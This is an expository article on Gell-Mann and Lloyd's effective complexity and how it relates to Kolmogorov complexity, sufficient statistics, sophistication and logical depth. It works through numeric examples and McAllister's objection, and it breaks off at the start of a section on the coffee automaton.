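# Effective complexity: Gell-Mann and Lloyd's measure and its relation to algorithmic information

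## What do Gell-Mann and Lloyd mean by effective complexity?

Effective complexity measures how complex an object is by the length, in bits, of the shortest description of its regularities. This description leaves out whatever is random or incidental. The object can be anything that a string of zeros and ones can encode, such as a text, a genome or the positions of the molecules in a gas. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann proposed the measure in the 1990s and developed it with Seth Lloyd, also a physicist.

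Gell-Mann and Lloyd defined effective complexity mathematically in *Information measures, effective complexity, and total information* (1996), published in the journal *Complexity*. They returned to the subject in *Effective Complexity* (2004), an Oxford University Press book chapter first issued in 2003 as a Santa Fe Institute working paper. They begin the chapter by conceding that no single quantity could capture every notion of complexity, then argue that effective complexity comes closest to what people mean by "complexity" in ordinary conversation and in most scientific discourse.

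### Algorithmic information content

Effective complexity builds on an older measure, algorithmic information content. The algorithmic information content of a string x, written K(x) and often called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer output x and then halt. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run. A string of a billion ones has a very small K(x), because the program needs only an instruction to print ones and a count of one billion, which takes about 30 bits to write. A record of a billion fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because no toss gives any information about the others and the program has to contain them all.

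K(x) therefore measures how far a string can be compressed, and random strings compress least. A page of random typing has a higher K(x) than a page of Shakespeare of the same length, because a program can use the patterns of English spelling and grammar to shorten the Shakespeare. In the online notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi rejects K(x) as a measure of complexity because "it's maximal for totally random things". According to Jain and Wadia (2019), in *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann*, Gell-Mann and Lloyd wanted a measure that would give a low value to both the coin tosses and the row of ones.

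Effective complexity depends on the choice of computer because K(x) does. The University of New Mexico's *Measures of Complexity*, a set of course slides, describes a machine with a built-in instruction to print the first ten even numbers, so a very short program can print that list. The effect of this choice is limited because any universal computer can imitate any other using a translating program of fixed length. Changing the computer therefore changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can be large relative to K(x) for short ones.

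More seriously, no program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose K(x) exceeds some number N. Writing down N takes only about log N bits, so for a large enough N the whole program is shorter than N bits. The program would then describe the string in fewer bits than the string's shortest description, which is a contradiction.

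A string can therefore look like noise and still have a short program that nobody has noticed. The New Mexico slides give the example 01110111011000110110101, which is the first nine Fibonacci numbers (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21) written in binary and run together. A short program could continue it indefinitely. In a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *Simplicity and complexity. Complex adaptive systems*, Gell-Mann gave the example of the second million bits of pi, which a reader would take for a random string until given a hint.

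### Regularities and accidents

Informally, Gell-Mann calls something complex if even a concise description of its regularities is long. Most of the examples in *Simplicity and Complexity* (Gell-Mann, 2001) are from everyday life. The plot of a novel is complex if it has many important characters, several subplots and frequent changes of scene. The United States tax code is complex, and so is a multinational corporation whose many subsidiaries sell different goods and have different styles of management.

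In his talks, Gell-Mann used three neckties as examples. The first had stripes in three colours that repeated at the same spacing, and one sentence is enough to describe it. The second, from an Italian fashion house, had a more elaborate pattern that would take somewhat longer to describe. The third was a hand-painted tie from Austin, Texas, and its pattern would need a very long description. Gell-Mann counted the pattern and ignored the soup and wine stains, though he granted that a dry cleaner might count the stains and ignore the pattern.

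To turn this into a definition, he needed a way to separate an object's regularities from its incidental features. He used the ensemble, a concept from statistical mechanics. He treats the object as one member of a large set of possible objects that share its regularities but differ in their incidental features, and gives each member a probability. For strings, an ensemble E is a computable probability distribution over strings, and K(E) is the length of the shortest program that computes the distribution.

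An object can be described in two parts, by specifying an ensemble and then the object's address within it. Gell-Mann compares the ensemble to a computer program and the address to the data that a user feeds in. A thousand neckties from the same loom would share an ensemble and differ only in their addresses, which would record details such as a loose thread or a slightly darker dye.

The length of a typical address is the entropy of the ensemble, H(E). Shalizi's companion page, *Information Theory*, explains entropy as the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which member has turned up. For N equally likely members, this is log₂ N. A thousand tosses of a fair coin have 2^1000 equally likely outcomes, so their entropy is 1,000 bits. When some members are much more likely than others, the entropy is lower because a good guesser asks about the likely ones first.

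Gell-Mann attributes most of the effective complexity we see around us to "frozen accidents", chance events that produce lasting regularities. He argues that the fundamental laws of physics seem to be simple, so they cannot account for much effective complexity by themselves. But the laws are probabilistic, and the history of the universe also depends on an immensely long series of chance events. Such an event is a source of randomness until it happens, and then it may fix a great deal of what follows over a long stretch of space and time. One example is the small quantum fluctuation that led to the formation of our galaxy, which was presumably unimportant on a cosmic scale but very important to everything in the galaxy. Another is that life uses right-handed sugars and left-handed amino acids, and hardly uses their mirror images. Theorists have tried to derive this asymmetry from the left-handed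 character of the weak nuclear force, but as far as Gell-Mann knew they had not succeeded, and he concludes that it is probably an accident inherited from very early organisms.

### The recipe

Any object belongs to many ensembles, so the definition must specify which one to use. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, go through the 1996 procedure step by step and define its terms precisely. They imagine a scientist who has a single piece of data, x, and wants a good theory of the random process that produced it. Each ensemble is a candidate theory. They describe the procedure as follows.

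The definition allows only ensembles for which x is typical, meaning that the probability of x is not much smaller than 2^(−H(E)). This threshold comes from a standard result in information theory. For example, a long sequence of biased coin tosses will almost certainly have a probability close to 2^(−H(E)). If x is far less probable than that, it would be a fluke under the theory, and a scientist should look for a better theory. Ay and colleagues write the condition as E(x) ≥ 2^(−H(E)(1+δ)), where δ is a small allowance.

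Of these ensembles, we keep only those whose total information, K(E) + H(E), is close to K(x). The two terms correspond to two demands on a theory, that it be simple (small K(E)) and that it not leave too much open (small H(E)). Ay and colleagues give the example of a uniform distribution over a billion possible physical theories, which is easy to state but explains our world badly because it gives every theory the same probability.

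The sum K(E) + H(E) is compared with K(x) because K(x) is roughly the smallest value the sum can take. A program for the ensemble, followed by the address of x within it, is itself a program for x, so together they cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for x. If x is typical of the ensemble, their combined length is about K(E) + H(E). An ensemble whose sum is close to K(x) therefore gives almost the shortest possible description of x. The tolerance, Δ, is the amount by which the sum may exceed K(x). It has to be at least a few bits, since otherwise no ensemble might qualify.

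The effective complexity of x is the minimum of K(E) over all ensembles E such that x is typical for E and K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ.

The last step, choosing the ensemble with the smallest K(E), keeps the measure from reducing to K(x), which it was meant to replace. One possible ensemble always contains only x. Its entropy is zero, and x is certain to occur. Describing this ensemble amounts to describing x, so its total information is about K(x) and it passes both tests. But it treats every accident in x as a regularity. Minimizing K(E) moves as much information as possible out of the description of the ensemble and into the address of x within it.

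Gell-Mann and Lloyd's own formulation in *Information measures, effective complexity, and total information* differs slightly from that of Ay and colleagues. Gell-Mann and Lloyd minimise the total information and then, subject to that, minimise the effective complexity, with a limit on computation time as a further condition. Ay and colleagues use a tolerance in place of the strict minimum and set no limit on computation time. They also require the program for an ensemble to compute the ensemble's entropy, which excludes computable ensembles whose entropy no program can compute.

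### A string of 1,000 bits

The table compares four ensembles for a string x of 1,000 bits, of which 900 are ones and 100 are zeros, with no other pattern. The entropies come from the usual formula, which gives 0.469 bits per toss for a coin that produces a one 90% of the time. The values of K(E) are assumptions, since nobody could compute the true ones. At this size, defining K with a different universal computer might easily change the values by more than they differ from one another.

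| Ensemble | K(E), assumed | H(E) | Total information | Is x typical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only x | 499 | 0 | 499 | Yes |
| 1,000 tosses, 90% ones | 30 | 469 | 499 | Yes |
| 1,000 tosses, fair coin | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 | Yes |
| 1,000 tosses, 99% ones | 30 | 81 | 111 | No |

The coin with 99% ones has by far the lowest total information, but x is not a typical outcome of it, which is why the typicality test is needed. Because x has 100 zeros, its probability under this ensemble is about 2^(−677), whereas a typical outcome has a probability of about 2^(−81). Specifying x within the ensemble would therefore take about 677 bits, so the total of 111 bits greatly understates the length of such a description.

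The fair coin has the opposite fault. It gives every string of 1,000 bits the same probability, so x is as typical as any other, but the ensemble takes no account of the surplus of ones and pays for this with an address of 1,000 bits. Its total is 521 bits above K(x), which is about 499, and any modest tolerance excludes it. (A tolerance of more than 521 bits would let it in, and the effective complexity of x would drop to 20. The answer does depend on Δ.)

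That leaves two candidates, the ensemble containing only x and the coin with 90% ones, which tie at 499 bits. The coin has the much shorter description, so the effective complexity of x is about 30 bits. Those 30 bits specify that the string has 1,000 digits and that about nine in ten are ones. The other 469 bits specify where the zeros are and count as chance.

On the same assumptions, a record of 1,000 fair tosses has a K(x) of about 1,020 bits, and the fair coin now meets the floor exactly. The record's effective complexity is about 20 bits. It has a much higher K(x) than the lopsided string but a slightly lower effective complexity. A string of 1,000 ones also has an effective complexity of about 20 bits, in this case because a short program produces the whole string. Gell-Mann and Lloyd intended both random and fully regular strings to count as simple.

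It is less clear that the recipe handles frozen accidents properly. Consider a string made of one patternless 100-bit block repeated ten times. The block is a small frozen accident, because chance produced it once and it then determined the rest of the string. Suppose the shortest program for the string takes 130 bits, 100 for the block and 30 for the rest. The ensemble containing only this string has a K(E) of 130 bits and no entropy. The ensemble of all strings made by repeating a random 100-bit block ten times has a K(E) of 30 bits and an entropy of 100 bits. Both totals are 130 bits, and the recipe selects the second ensemble. That choice treats the repetition as a regularity and the contents of the block as chance, so the effective complexity is only 30 bits.

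Informal accounts tend to include the particular outcome of an accident in effective complexity. The New Mexico slides, for instance, give the effective complexity of a string built around the block 10010 as the five bits of the block. Gell-Mann's remarks about amino acids suggest that such outcomes should count, and Jain and Wadia describe complex things as combining deterministic processes with a large number of historical accidents. Under the formal definition, the outcome counts only if someone declares that it matters. Gell-Mann and Lloyd allow for this with constraints, which restrict the allowed ensembles so that chosen features must count as regularities. If every member of every allowed ensemble must repeat this particular block, the effective complexity of the string rises from 30 bits to about 130.

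## How does it relate to other measures based on shortest programs?

The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov split the shortest description of an object into regularities and accidents before Gell-Mann and Lloyd did. In a 1974 talk, he used finite sets where they use ensembles. Many people later rediscovered the idea, as Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) recount in *Algorithmic statistics*, a survey of the field. Effective complexity is therefore closely related to other measures, and theorems about one often carry over to the others. To prove such theorems, Ay and colleagues needed an exact definition, with a parameter for each of the two allowances in the recipe.

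### The formal definition

For a typicality allowance δ and a tolerance Δ, neither of them negative, Ay and colleagues write the effective complexity of x as 𝓔_{δ,Δ}(x). It is the smallest K(E) that an ensemble can have while satisfying two inequalities:

−log₂ E(x) ≤ (1+δ)H(E)

K(E) + H(E) − K(x) ≤ Δ

The first is the typicality test, restated in bits, and the second is the limit on total information. If no ensemble satisfies both, the value is infinite, but this cannot happen once Δ exceeds a constant that depends only on the universal computer. The other parameter, δ, loosens the typicality test in proportion to the entropy. With δ = 0.01 and an entropy of 469 bits, a string passes if its probability is at least about 2^(−474).

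With δ in the definition, we can work out how far total information can fall below K(x). The calculation relies on K counting only self-delimiting programs, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another. A computer reading two such programs in a row can detect where the first ends, so we can join them without a separator.

A computer that has a program for E can build a code for the members of the ensemble, with short code words for likely members and long ones for unlikely members. If four strings have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 will do. In general, a string s can have a code word of −log₂ E(s) bits, rounded up. A program for E followed by the code word for x is a program for x, so

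K(x) ≤ K(E) − log₂ E(x) + constant.

If x is typical, −log₂ E(x) is at most (1+δ)H(E), and therefore

K(x) ≤ K(E) + (1+δ)H(E) + constant ≤ (1+δ)(K(E) + H(E)) + constant.

So the total information is at least about K(x)/(1+δ). When δ = 0, this lower bound is K(x), to within a constant. When δ = 0.01, it is about 1% lower, a difference of roughly 10,000 bits if K(x) is a million bits.

### Most strings are simple and a few are not

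Ay and colleagues use the definition to prove that random strings have low effective complexity, as Gell-Mann and Lloyd intended. They call a string x of n bits r-incompressible if K(x) ≥ n + K(n) − r. The term K(n) appears because a self-delimiting program for a patternless string must encode the string's length as well as its bits. Most strings are r-incompressible even for modest r, since the fraction that are not is at most a constant times 2^(−r).

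The ensemble that gives all strings of n bits the same probability has entropy n. Describing it requires only the number n, so its total information is n + K(n) plus a constant. For an r-incompressible string x of n bits, this total is within r bits plus a constant of K(x). If Δ is at least as large as this difference, the ensemble qualifies, and the effective complexity of x is at most about log₂ n. For a typical string of a million bits, this bound is about 20 bits plus smaller terms.

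Almost all strings are incompressible and therefore effectively simple, but a counting argument from Vereshchagin and Shen's survey shows how to find a complex one. Fewer than 2^301 finite sets have a description of at most 300 bits. Those with at most 2^600 members together contain fewer than 2^901 strings, so they miss most of the 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits. Let u be the first 1,000-bit string, in alphabetical order, that belongs to none of these sets.

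This string has a fairly short description. Finding u takes a list of the sets, which depends on which programs of up to 300 bits eventually halt. A computer can work this out if it is given the one that runs longest before halting. It runs that program to the end and all the others for the same number of steps, and any program still running will never halt. So K(u) is only about 300 bits, ignoring terms of the order of log n. But any set that contains u and has a description of 300 bits or fewer has more than 2^600 members, so its total information exceeds 600 bits, about twice K(u). No modest tolerance would allow that much, so the only good models of u are about as complex as u.

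Kolmogorov called such strings non-stochastic. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi proved a sharper result about them in *Algorithmic Statistics* (2001). Ay and colleagues use it to show that for every n, there is a string of n bits with an effective complexity of at least (1−δ)n − (1+2δ)log₂ n, minus smaller terms. If δ is zero, this bound is very close to n.

Such strings are extremely rare, even as the products of elaborate processes. Vereshchagin and Shen consider a program that may toss coins. The probability that it outputs a string of n bits for which no model of α bits or fewer is good is at most 2^(−α) times a factor that grows only as a power of n. They credit Leonid Levin with the explanation that non-stochastic strings contain a great deal of information about which programs halt, and a random process is very unlikely to produce much information about any fixed sequence. They regard it as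 a philosophical question whether non-stochastic strings ever occur in the real world.

This is awkward for a measure that Gell-Mann wanted to apply to novels and living things. On his account, these result from simple laws and a long series of chance events. If a short program with access to coin tosses could simulate that history, then the effective complexity of a genome is almost certainly no more than a modest multiple of log n, provided that Δ is also of that order. Gell-Mann and Lloyd wrote, "If we impose no other conditions, every entity would come out simple!" and recommended adding constraints. *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2011) points out that this remark is not strictly true, because of the rare complex strings. The paper proves a version of it for typical outputs of any random process whose statistics do not change over time,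 with a tolerance that grows in proportion to the string's length.

### Minimal sufficient statistics

In ordinary statistics, a sufficient statistic is a summary of a sample that keeps all the sample's information about an unknown parameter. For tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient. Given that number, every order of heads and tails is equally likely whatever the bias, so the order adds no information about the bias. Kolmogorov's approach applies the same idea to a single string, where the summary is a finite set containing the string.

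The structure function of x gives, for each number k, the size of the smallest such set that k bits can describe:

h(k) = the minimum of log₂|A| over finite sets A that contain x and have K(A) ≤ k.

Here |A| is the number of members of A, so log₂|A| is the number of bits needed to pick out x given A. As k grows, more sets become available and the curve falls. It reaches zero when k is about K(x), because the set containing only x is then available. Up to terms of order log n, the curve stays on or above the line k + h(k) = K(x), because a set and the position of x within it together describe x.

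The minimal sufficient statistic is the simplest set for which the two-part description is within Δ bits of the shortest possible, so it lies where the curve first comes within Δ bits of the line. The curve stays close to the line beyond that point, because cutting the set into 2^s equal pieces and specifying the piece that contains x adds s bits to the description of the set and removes s bits from the address. The smaller sets give the same total length, but using them means counting some accidents as regularities.

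For a random string, the curve meets the line almost at once, at the set of all strings of the same length. For the lopsided string of 1,000 bits, it meets the line at about 30 bits, at the set of all strings of that length with exactly 100 zeros. For u, the curve stays above 600 until k is about 300, then drops to zero. Vereshchagin and Shen give a theorem that almost any curve between these extremes is the curve of some string, so two strings with the same K(x) may differ completely in how K(x) divides into regularities and accidents.

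Minimal sufficient statistics and effective complexity nearly coincide because we can convert their models into one another. Giving the members of a set A equal probabilities turns it into an ensemble with entropy log₂|A|, in which every member is typical. To convert an ensemble E into a set, we take all strings with probability at least 2^(−H(E)(1+δ)). Since probabilities add up to 1, there are at most 2^(H(E)(1+δ)) of these strings, and a program that computes E and its entropy needs only a few more bits to list them.

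The complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic therefore equals the effective complexity up to terms of the order of log n, if we also allow a shift in Δ. The shift is about log n when δ is zero, but otherwise it includes a term δK(x), which grows with the complexity of the string. For some strings, even a small shift in Δ changes the effective complexity a great deal.

Gács and colleagues had already objected to results with logarithmic error terms. For a very regular string, such a term may be larger than everything else in the equation, and we most want to measure the structure of regular strings. The lopsided string, for example, has an effective complexity of about 30 bits, and the theorems allow an error of some unspecified multiple of log₂ 1,000, which is about 10.

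### Sophistication

Koppel, in *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication* (1987), used programs in place of sets. His measure, sophistication, was meant to formalize the amount of planning that went into a string. He defined it for infinite strings, and Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow later simplified it for finite ones. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, by Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), uses the simplified form, which divides the description of x into a program p and an input d, such that p prints x when given d. The combined length of p and d must be within c bits of the length of the shortest description of x, and the sophistication of x is the length of the shortest p that meets these conditions.

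The program p must also be total, meaning it halts on every input. Without this condition, p could be a general-purpose interpreter and d the shortest program for x. The interpreter has a fixed length, so every string would have the same small sophistication.

| Measure | Model of the regularities | Bits counted for the rest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective complexity | Ensemble E | H(E) | Smallest K(E) |
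| Minimal sufficient statistic | Finite set A | log₂\|A\| | Smallest K(A) |
| Sophistication | Total program p | Length of the input d | Shortest p |

Only effective complexity needs a separate test of typicality. It uses entropy, which is an average over the whole ensemble, and identifying a particular string may take many more bits than that average. The other two measures count the bits needed to identify x itself, so description length alone rules out a model that fits x badly.

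Antunes and colleagues report that all three measures agree up to logarithmic terms in the value and the tolerance. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025), a review of complexity measures, defines sophistication as the size of the minimal sufficient statistic. Without constraints, then, effective complexity largely restates Kolmogorov's idea in the language of statistical mechanics. The constraints seem to be new. Ay and colleagues knew of no one besides Gell-Mann and Lloyd who had explicitly built an observer's prior knowledge into a measure of complexity.

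### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure based on a program's running time instead of its length. His *Complexity in the Universe* calls an object logically deep if it contains internal evidence of a long computation, or of a physical process that a computer would need a long time to simulate. A fossil is deep because it is plausible only as the result of a long evolution, while the matching surfaces of a broken piece of glass are not deep because a hammer can produce them in an instant.

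Ay and colleagues define depth with plain complexity, C(x), the length of the shortest program for x when programs need not be self-delimiting. C(x) is slightly smaller than K(x). We can make any program self-delimiting by first stating its length, so K(x) is at most about C(x) + K(C(x)), where K(C(x)) is the number of bits needed to describe C(x). For a random string of a million bits, K(x) is about 20 bits larger than C(x).

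The logical depth of x at significance level z is the least running time among programs for x that have at most C(x) + z bits. The allowance z is necessary because the shortest program may be slow when another, only a few bits longer, is fast. A string of zeros is shallow, and so are random strings, since a program that contains the string and prints it is fast and nearly as short as possible for a random string. The second million digits of pi may be deep, because the known short programs for them have to compute pi first, but nobody had proved this when Bennett wrote.

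Ay and colleagues connect depth with effective complexity for strings they call well-behaved, for which K(x) is not much smaller than C(x) + K(C(x)). Most strings are well-behaved. For any increasing function f that a short program can compute, a well-behaved string has depth greater than f(C(x)) if its effective complexity exceeds K(C(x)) by more than a certain number of bits. That number depends on z and on the length of the program for f, and Δ must be large enough to cover similar terms.

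The function f can grow enormously fast and still have a short program. One example is a tower of n copies of the number n, each the exponent of the one below. For n = 3 this is 3^(3^3), or about 7.6 trillion, and for n = 4 it has more than 10^153 digits. The threshold is low because K(C(x)) is at most about log₂ n for a string of n bits. For a string of a million bits, that is at most about 20 bits, plus the constants.

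To prove the theorem, suppose that x is not deep. Then some program of at most y = C(x) + z bits prints x within f(y) steps, so x belongs to the set of all strings that programs of at most y bits print within f(y) steps. A computer can list this set by running every such program for f(y) steps and then stopping. Without the time limit, the computer could not determine when the list was complete. A description of the set therefore needs only y and f, which takes about K(C(x)) bits plus the terms for z and f. There are fewer than 2^(y+1) such programs, so the entropy of the set, with equal probabilities, is less than y + 1. Its total information is therefore about C(x) + K(C(x)), which is close to K(x) because x is well-behaved. Since x is a typical member of the set, its effective complexity is no more than about K(C(x)).

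Incompressible strings fall just below the threshold, with an effective complexity of at most about K(C(x)), and most of them are as shallow as a string can be. Ay and colleagues compare the jump in depth at this point to a phase transition, such as the freezing of water.

### Deep strings that are not complex

The converse of the theorem is false, because a string can be deep and still have low effective complexity. Gell-Mann gives the energy levels of atomic nuclei as an example. Around 1950, physicists expected the laws behind these levels to be extremely complex. They later came to believe that two simple theories explain the levels very well. These are quantum chromodynamics, which describes quarks and gluons, and quantum electrodynamics, which describes electromagnetism. But the calculations are so long that the computers of 2001 could not carry them out properly. Gell-Mann concludes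 that, if the theories are correct, the energy levels have very little effective complexity and a great deal of logical depth. He adds that it is often hard to tell effective complexity from logical depth.

The nuclear example depends on nobody finding a faster method, but Bennett constructs a string that is certainly deep. A computer running a random program has some probability of printing a given string of N bits within 2^N steps. Over all such strings, these probabilities add up to at most 1, so some must be smaller than 2^(−N/2). Bennett's string is the first one whose probability is below that threshold. Fast programs almost never produce it, yet a short program can find it using only the number N and a fixed procedure. The ensemble containing only this string has a description of about log₂ N bits and no entropy, so the string's effective complexity is tiny.

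Antunes and colleagues show that the converse does hold if we measure time on a much coarser scale. They convert a running time t into bits by taking the length of the shortest program that runs for at least t steps and then halts. Bennett's string has a depth of only about log₂ N bits on this scale, since a short program can run for that long. With this conversion, depth equals sophistication up to logarithmic terms in the value and the tolerance, so it also equals effective complexity. Koppel had proved a similar equivalence for infinite strings in 1987. Vereshchagin and Shen take the agreement between these many definitions as a sign that they all capture a fundamental property of a string.

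High effective complexity has little bearing on ordinary computation, because no nearly shortest program could print a string with effective complexity well above the threshold in the lifetime of the universe. It is also doubtful that the models of such strings describe anything particular to them. Antunes and colleagues explain that a computer can derive a nearly minimal sufficient set for x from the first part of a single number, the count of programs of length C(x) that halt. Unrelated strings may therefore have models that contain much the same information about halting programs. Nikolay Vereshchagin and others have argued that such a model can hardly count as x with the noise removed. They propose admitting a set as a model only if a short total program can compute it from x. Sophistication can be much larger under this rule, and some random experiments have a non-negligible chance of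 producing strings whose sophistication is large in this sense.

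## Does an object have a single effective complexity, and can it be measured?

The philosopher James McAllister argued that an object has no effective complexity of its own, because nothing in the object determines which of its features are regularities and which are noise. His main example is a record of air temperatures, which contains several overlapping cycles. Temperatures rise and fall daily as the Earth turns and yearly as it orbits the Sun. They also follow an 11-year cycle in the Sun's activity and a cycle of about 21,000 years in the orientation of the Earth's axis and orbit.

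McAllister (2003), in *Effective Complexity as a Measure of Information Content*, argues that the effective complexity of such a record depends on what the investigators are interested in. A weather forecaster may count the daily cycle as the regularity and treat slower changes as incidental, while someone who studies ice ages may do the reverse, so they would get different values from the same data.

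A bare string of digits has no physical interpretation, so a formal rule has to pick out its regularities. One rule is to choose the simplest pattern, which treats almost everything as noise, so the effective complexity is close to zero. Another is to choose the pattern that leaves the least noise, which is the whole string, so the effective complexity equals K(x). Any compromise has to weigh simplicity against noise, and McAllister argues that the weighting would be arbitrary. He concludes that effective complexity is unsuitable as a measure of information content.

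### Is the weighting arbitrary?

The formal definition compromises between K(E) and H(E) by adding them with equal weight. Both terms are lengths in bits, and they measure two parts of one description. Ay and colleagues interpret the sum as roughly the average length of a description that first specifies the ensemble and then picks out a member. With any other weights, the sum would no longer be the length of a description.

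We can also test how much the weight matters. For the string of 1,000 bits with 900 ones, suppose that we multiply K(E) by a weight w and choose the ensemble with the smallest value of wK(E) + H(E). Using the earlier figures, and leaving out the coin for which the string is not typical, we get:

| Weight on K(E) | Ensemble chosen | K(E) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Only x | 499 |
| Between 1 and about 53 | 1,000 tosses, 90% ones | 30 |
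| Above about 53 | 1,000 tosses, fair coin | 20 |

At a weight of exactly 1, the top two ensembles tie, and the definition selects the simpler one. The top and bottom rows are McAllister's two trivial answers, but the middle row covers a wide range of weights because specifying the coin's bias takes 10 bits and saves 531. A pattern that took 10 bits and saved only 12 would stop being selected at a weight of 1.2, so his objection is stronger for faint patterns.

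The formal definition also treats the temperature record differently from McAllister's investigators, because it does not choose one cycle. Including a cycle in the ensemble shortens the total description whenever the cycle saves more bits than it takes to describe. Ten years of hourly readings contain about 87,600 values. If the daily cycle takes 300 bits to describe and saves a tenth of a bit per reading, including it shortens the total by more than 8,000 bits. The 21,000-year cycle would hardly show in so short a record, but the yearly cycle may also shorten the total. If it does, an ensemble with only the daily cycle would have too much total information to qualify.

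McAllister is still right that the data alone do not determine a single number. Someone has to choose an encoding of the object, a universal computer, the two allowances δ and Δ, and any constraints. The choice of computer matters little for long strings, but the tolerance and the constraints can matter a lot.

Raising Δ admits more ensembles, so it can lower the effective complexity but never raise it. The lopsided string's effective complexity drops from 30 bits to 20 when Δ reaches about 521 bits. Ay and colleagues show that every string of length n has a similar threshold, at about n + log₂ n − K(x) bits. Above that threshold, the ensemble of all strings of length n qualifies and the string counts as simple. A million-bit string that compresses to 400,000 bits becomes simple by the time Δ reaches about 600,000 bits.

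### Constraints and context

Gell-Mann accepted that the choice of features to study is "to some extent subjective". A dry cleaner, for example, cares about the stains on a tie and ignores the pattern. If a constraint allows only ensembles in which every tie has a particular wine stain in a particular place, the stain becomes part of the description of the ensemble, not of the information that picks out one tie within it, and the effective complexity rises.

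However, constraints cannot exclude the pattern from the effective complexity. They only remove ensembles, so they never lower the minimum. If they remove every ensemble that includes the pattern, the remaining ones have far too much total information to qualify at any modest tolerance, and the effective complexity is infinite. A dry cleaner who wants to ignore the pattern has to encode something else, such as a map of the stains, and a forecaster who wants to ignore the yearly cycle has to subtract it from the data first.

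Ay and colleagues define a constraint as a set C of allowed ensembles and take the minimum of K(E) within that set. In physics, C often contains the ensembles for which the average of some measurable quantity lies in a given range. They imagine a scientist who wants a theory of the present state of the universe and considers it important that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137. This scientist accepts only ensembles whose average value for the constant is close to 1/137. A scientist who regards the value as an accident will tend to find a lower effective complexity for the same universe.

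Constraints can also express what an observer already knows. A physicist who has measured the molecules of a gas usually also knows its temperature or total energy, and can reject any ensemble that conflicts with this knowledge.

A constraint can add only a limited amount to a random string's effective complexity. Ay and colleagues prove that a random n-bit string that satisfies a constraint C has an effective complexity of at most about log₂ n + K(C), where K(C) is the length of the shortest program that tests whether a string satisfies C. The proof assumes that such a program exists, that the tolerance is large enough to cover K(C), and that any mixture of allowed ensembles is also allowed. Any substantial effective complexity in such a string therefore comes from the constraint that the observer imposed.

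One reply to McAllister is that the value does depend on context but is unique once the context is fixed. On this view, effective complexity describes the investigation as well as the object. If two scientists get different values from the same data, it is because they set out to explain different things.

Lloyd takes a similar view in a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 249*. He agrees that someone has to decide which information is important, but thinks effective complexity becomes precise once we specify a setting and a purpose. A bacterium in the gut has to take in food and reproduce, so its effective complexity must include at least the organization that lets it do so. For a car, he would count the blueprint and the manufacturing instructions needed to meet its functional requirements. It matters that the car resists rust, but not where each atom is.

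The strength of this reply depends on how precisely the context is specified. The requirement "the car must not rust" does not by itself define a set of allowed probability distributions, and two engineers could translate it into different sets. They would then get different effective complexities for the same car and the same purpose.

### When the tolerance grows with the string

Gell-Mann and Lloyd remarked that without constraints every entity would come out simple. In 2011, Ay and colleagues proved a version of this for stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time. If the tolerance for the first n bits of output is εn, where ε is any fixed positive number, then with probability 1 the effective complexity of those bits is at most about log₂ n once n is large enough. This holds even if no program can compute the probabilities of the process.

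The proof uses Lempel–Ziv compression, the method behind zip files. The first case is a process that is not a mixture of simpler stationary processes. Lempel–Ziv then compresses a long output x of n bits to about hn bits, where h is the entropy of the process per bit of output, and K(x) is also about hn. The proof then uses the set of all n-bit strings that Lempel–Ziv compresses to fewer than rn bits, where r is a number slightly larger than h.

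A long output x will almost certainly belong to this set. The set has at most 2^(rn) members, so its entropy is at most rn. A program can list the set given only n, r and the compression method, which together take about log₂ n bits to specify for large n. The total information is therefore at most about rn + log₂ n, and if r is close enough to h, this is within εn of K(x). The result extends to mixtures because each output behaves like a typical output of one component.

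The ensemble in this proof shows how far the string compresses, but not which patterns make it compressible. Two processes with the same entropy per bit can therefore share an ensemble even if their patterns have nothing in common. For example, a process might toss a fair coin for each bit, except that every hundredth bit copies the one before it. The copying shortens the description of a million-bit string by about 10,000 bits. With ε = 0.02, the tolerance is 20,000 bits, so the ensemble of all million-bit strings qualifies and the copying is treated as random.

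A smaller ε only delays the loss. Even if a process takes a million bits to describe, the effective complexity of its output eventually falls to about log₂ n, roughly the number of bits needed to state the output's length. The theorem therefore gives only qualified support to Gell-Mann and Lloyd's remark, because the tolerance under which the strings count as simple may be large enough to discard their structure. Ay and colleagues conclude that the measure needs to be modified, for instance by adding constraints, to reflect the complexity of the process that produced a string.

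They also define a version without Δ, which they call coarse effective complexity. It follows a change that Antunes and Fortnow had made to sophistication. Instead of setting a limit on excess total information, it counts the excess as a cost:

coarse effective complexity of x = the minimum of K(E) + [K(E) + H(E) − K(x)] over ensembles E for which x is typical.

For the lopsided string, the coin with 90% ones scores 30 bits, because it has no excess. The fair coin scores 20 + 521 = 541 bits, and the ensemble containing only x scores 499 bits. The string's effective complexity is therefore 30 bits, and finding it doesn't require choosing a tolerance.

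Coarse effective complexity is never much more than half the string's length, n. If K(x) is below about n/2, the ensemble containing only x gives a score of about K(x). If K(x) is higher, the ensemble of all n-bit strings gives a score of about n − K(x), plus a term of order log n. Some strings have values close to n/2 when δ is small, but for long typical outputs of a stationary process, the value is below any fixed fraction of n.

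The formula amounts to minimizing 2K(E) + H(E), since K(x) is the same for every ensemble. It replaces the choice of Δ with a weight of two on K(E), the kind of weighting McAllister objected to. For the lopsided string, any weight between 1 and about 53 would select the same ensemble.

### The coffee automaton

Even with all these choices made, no program can compute effective complexity for every string. It is also harder to estimate than K(x). Compressing x gives an upper limit on K(x), but showing that an ensemble qualifies requires a lower limit, because the ensemble's total information must not be far above K(x). Compression cannot provide that lower limit.

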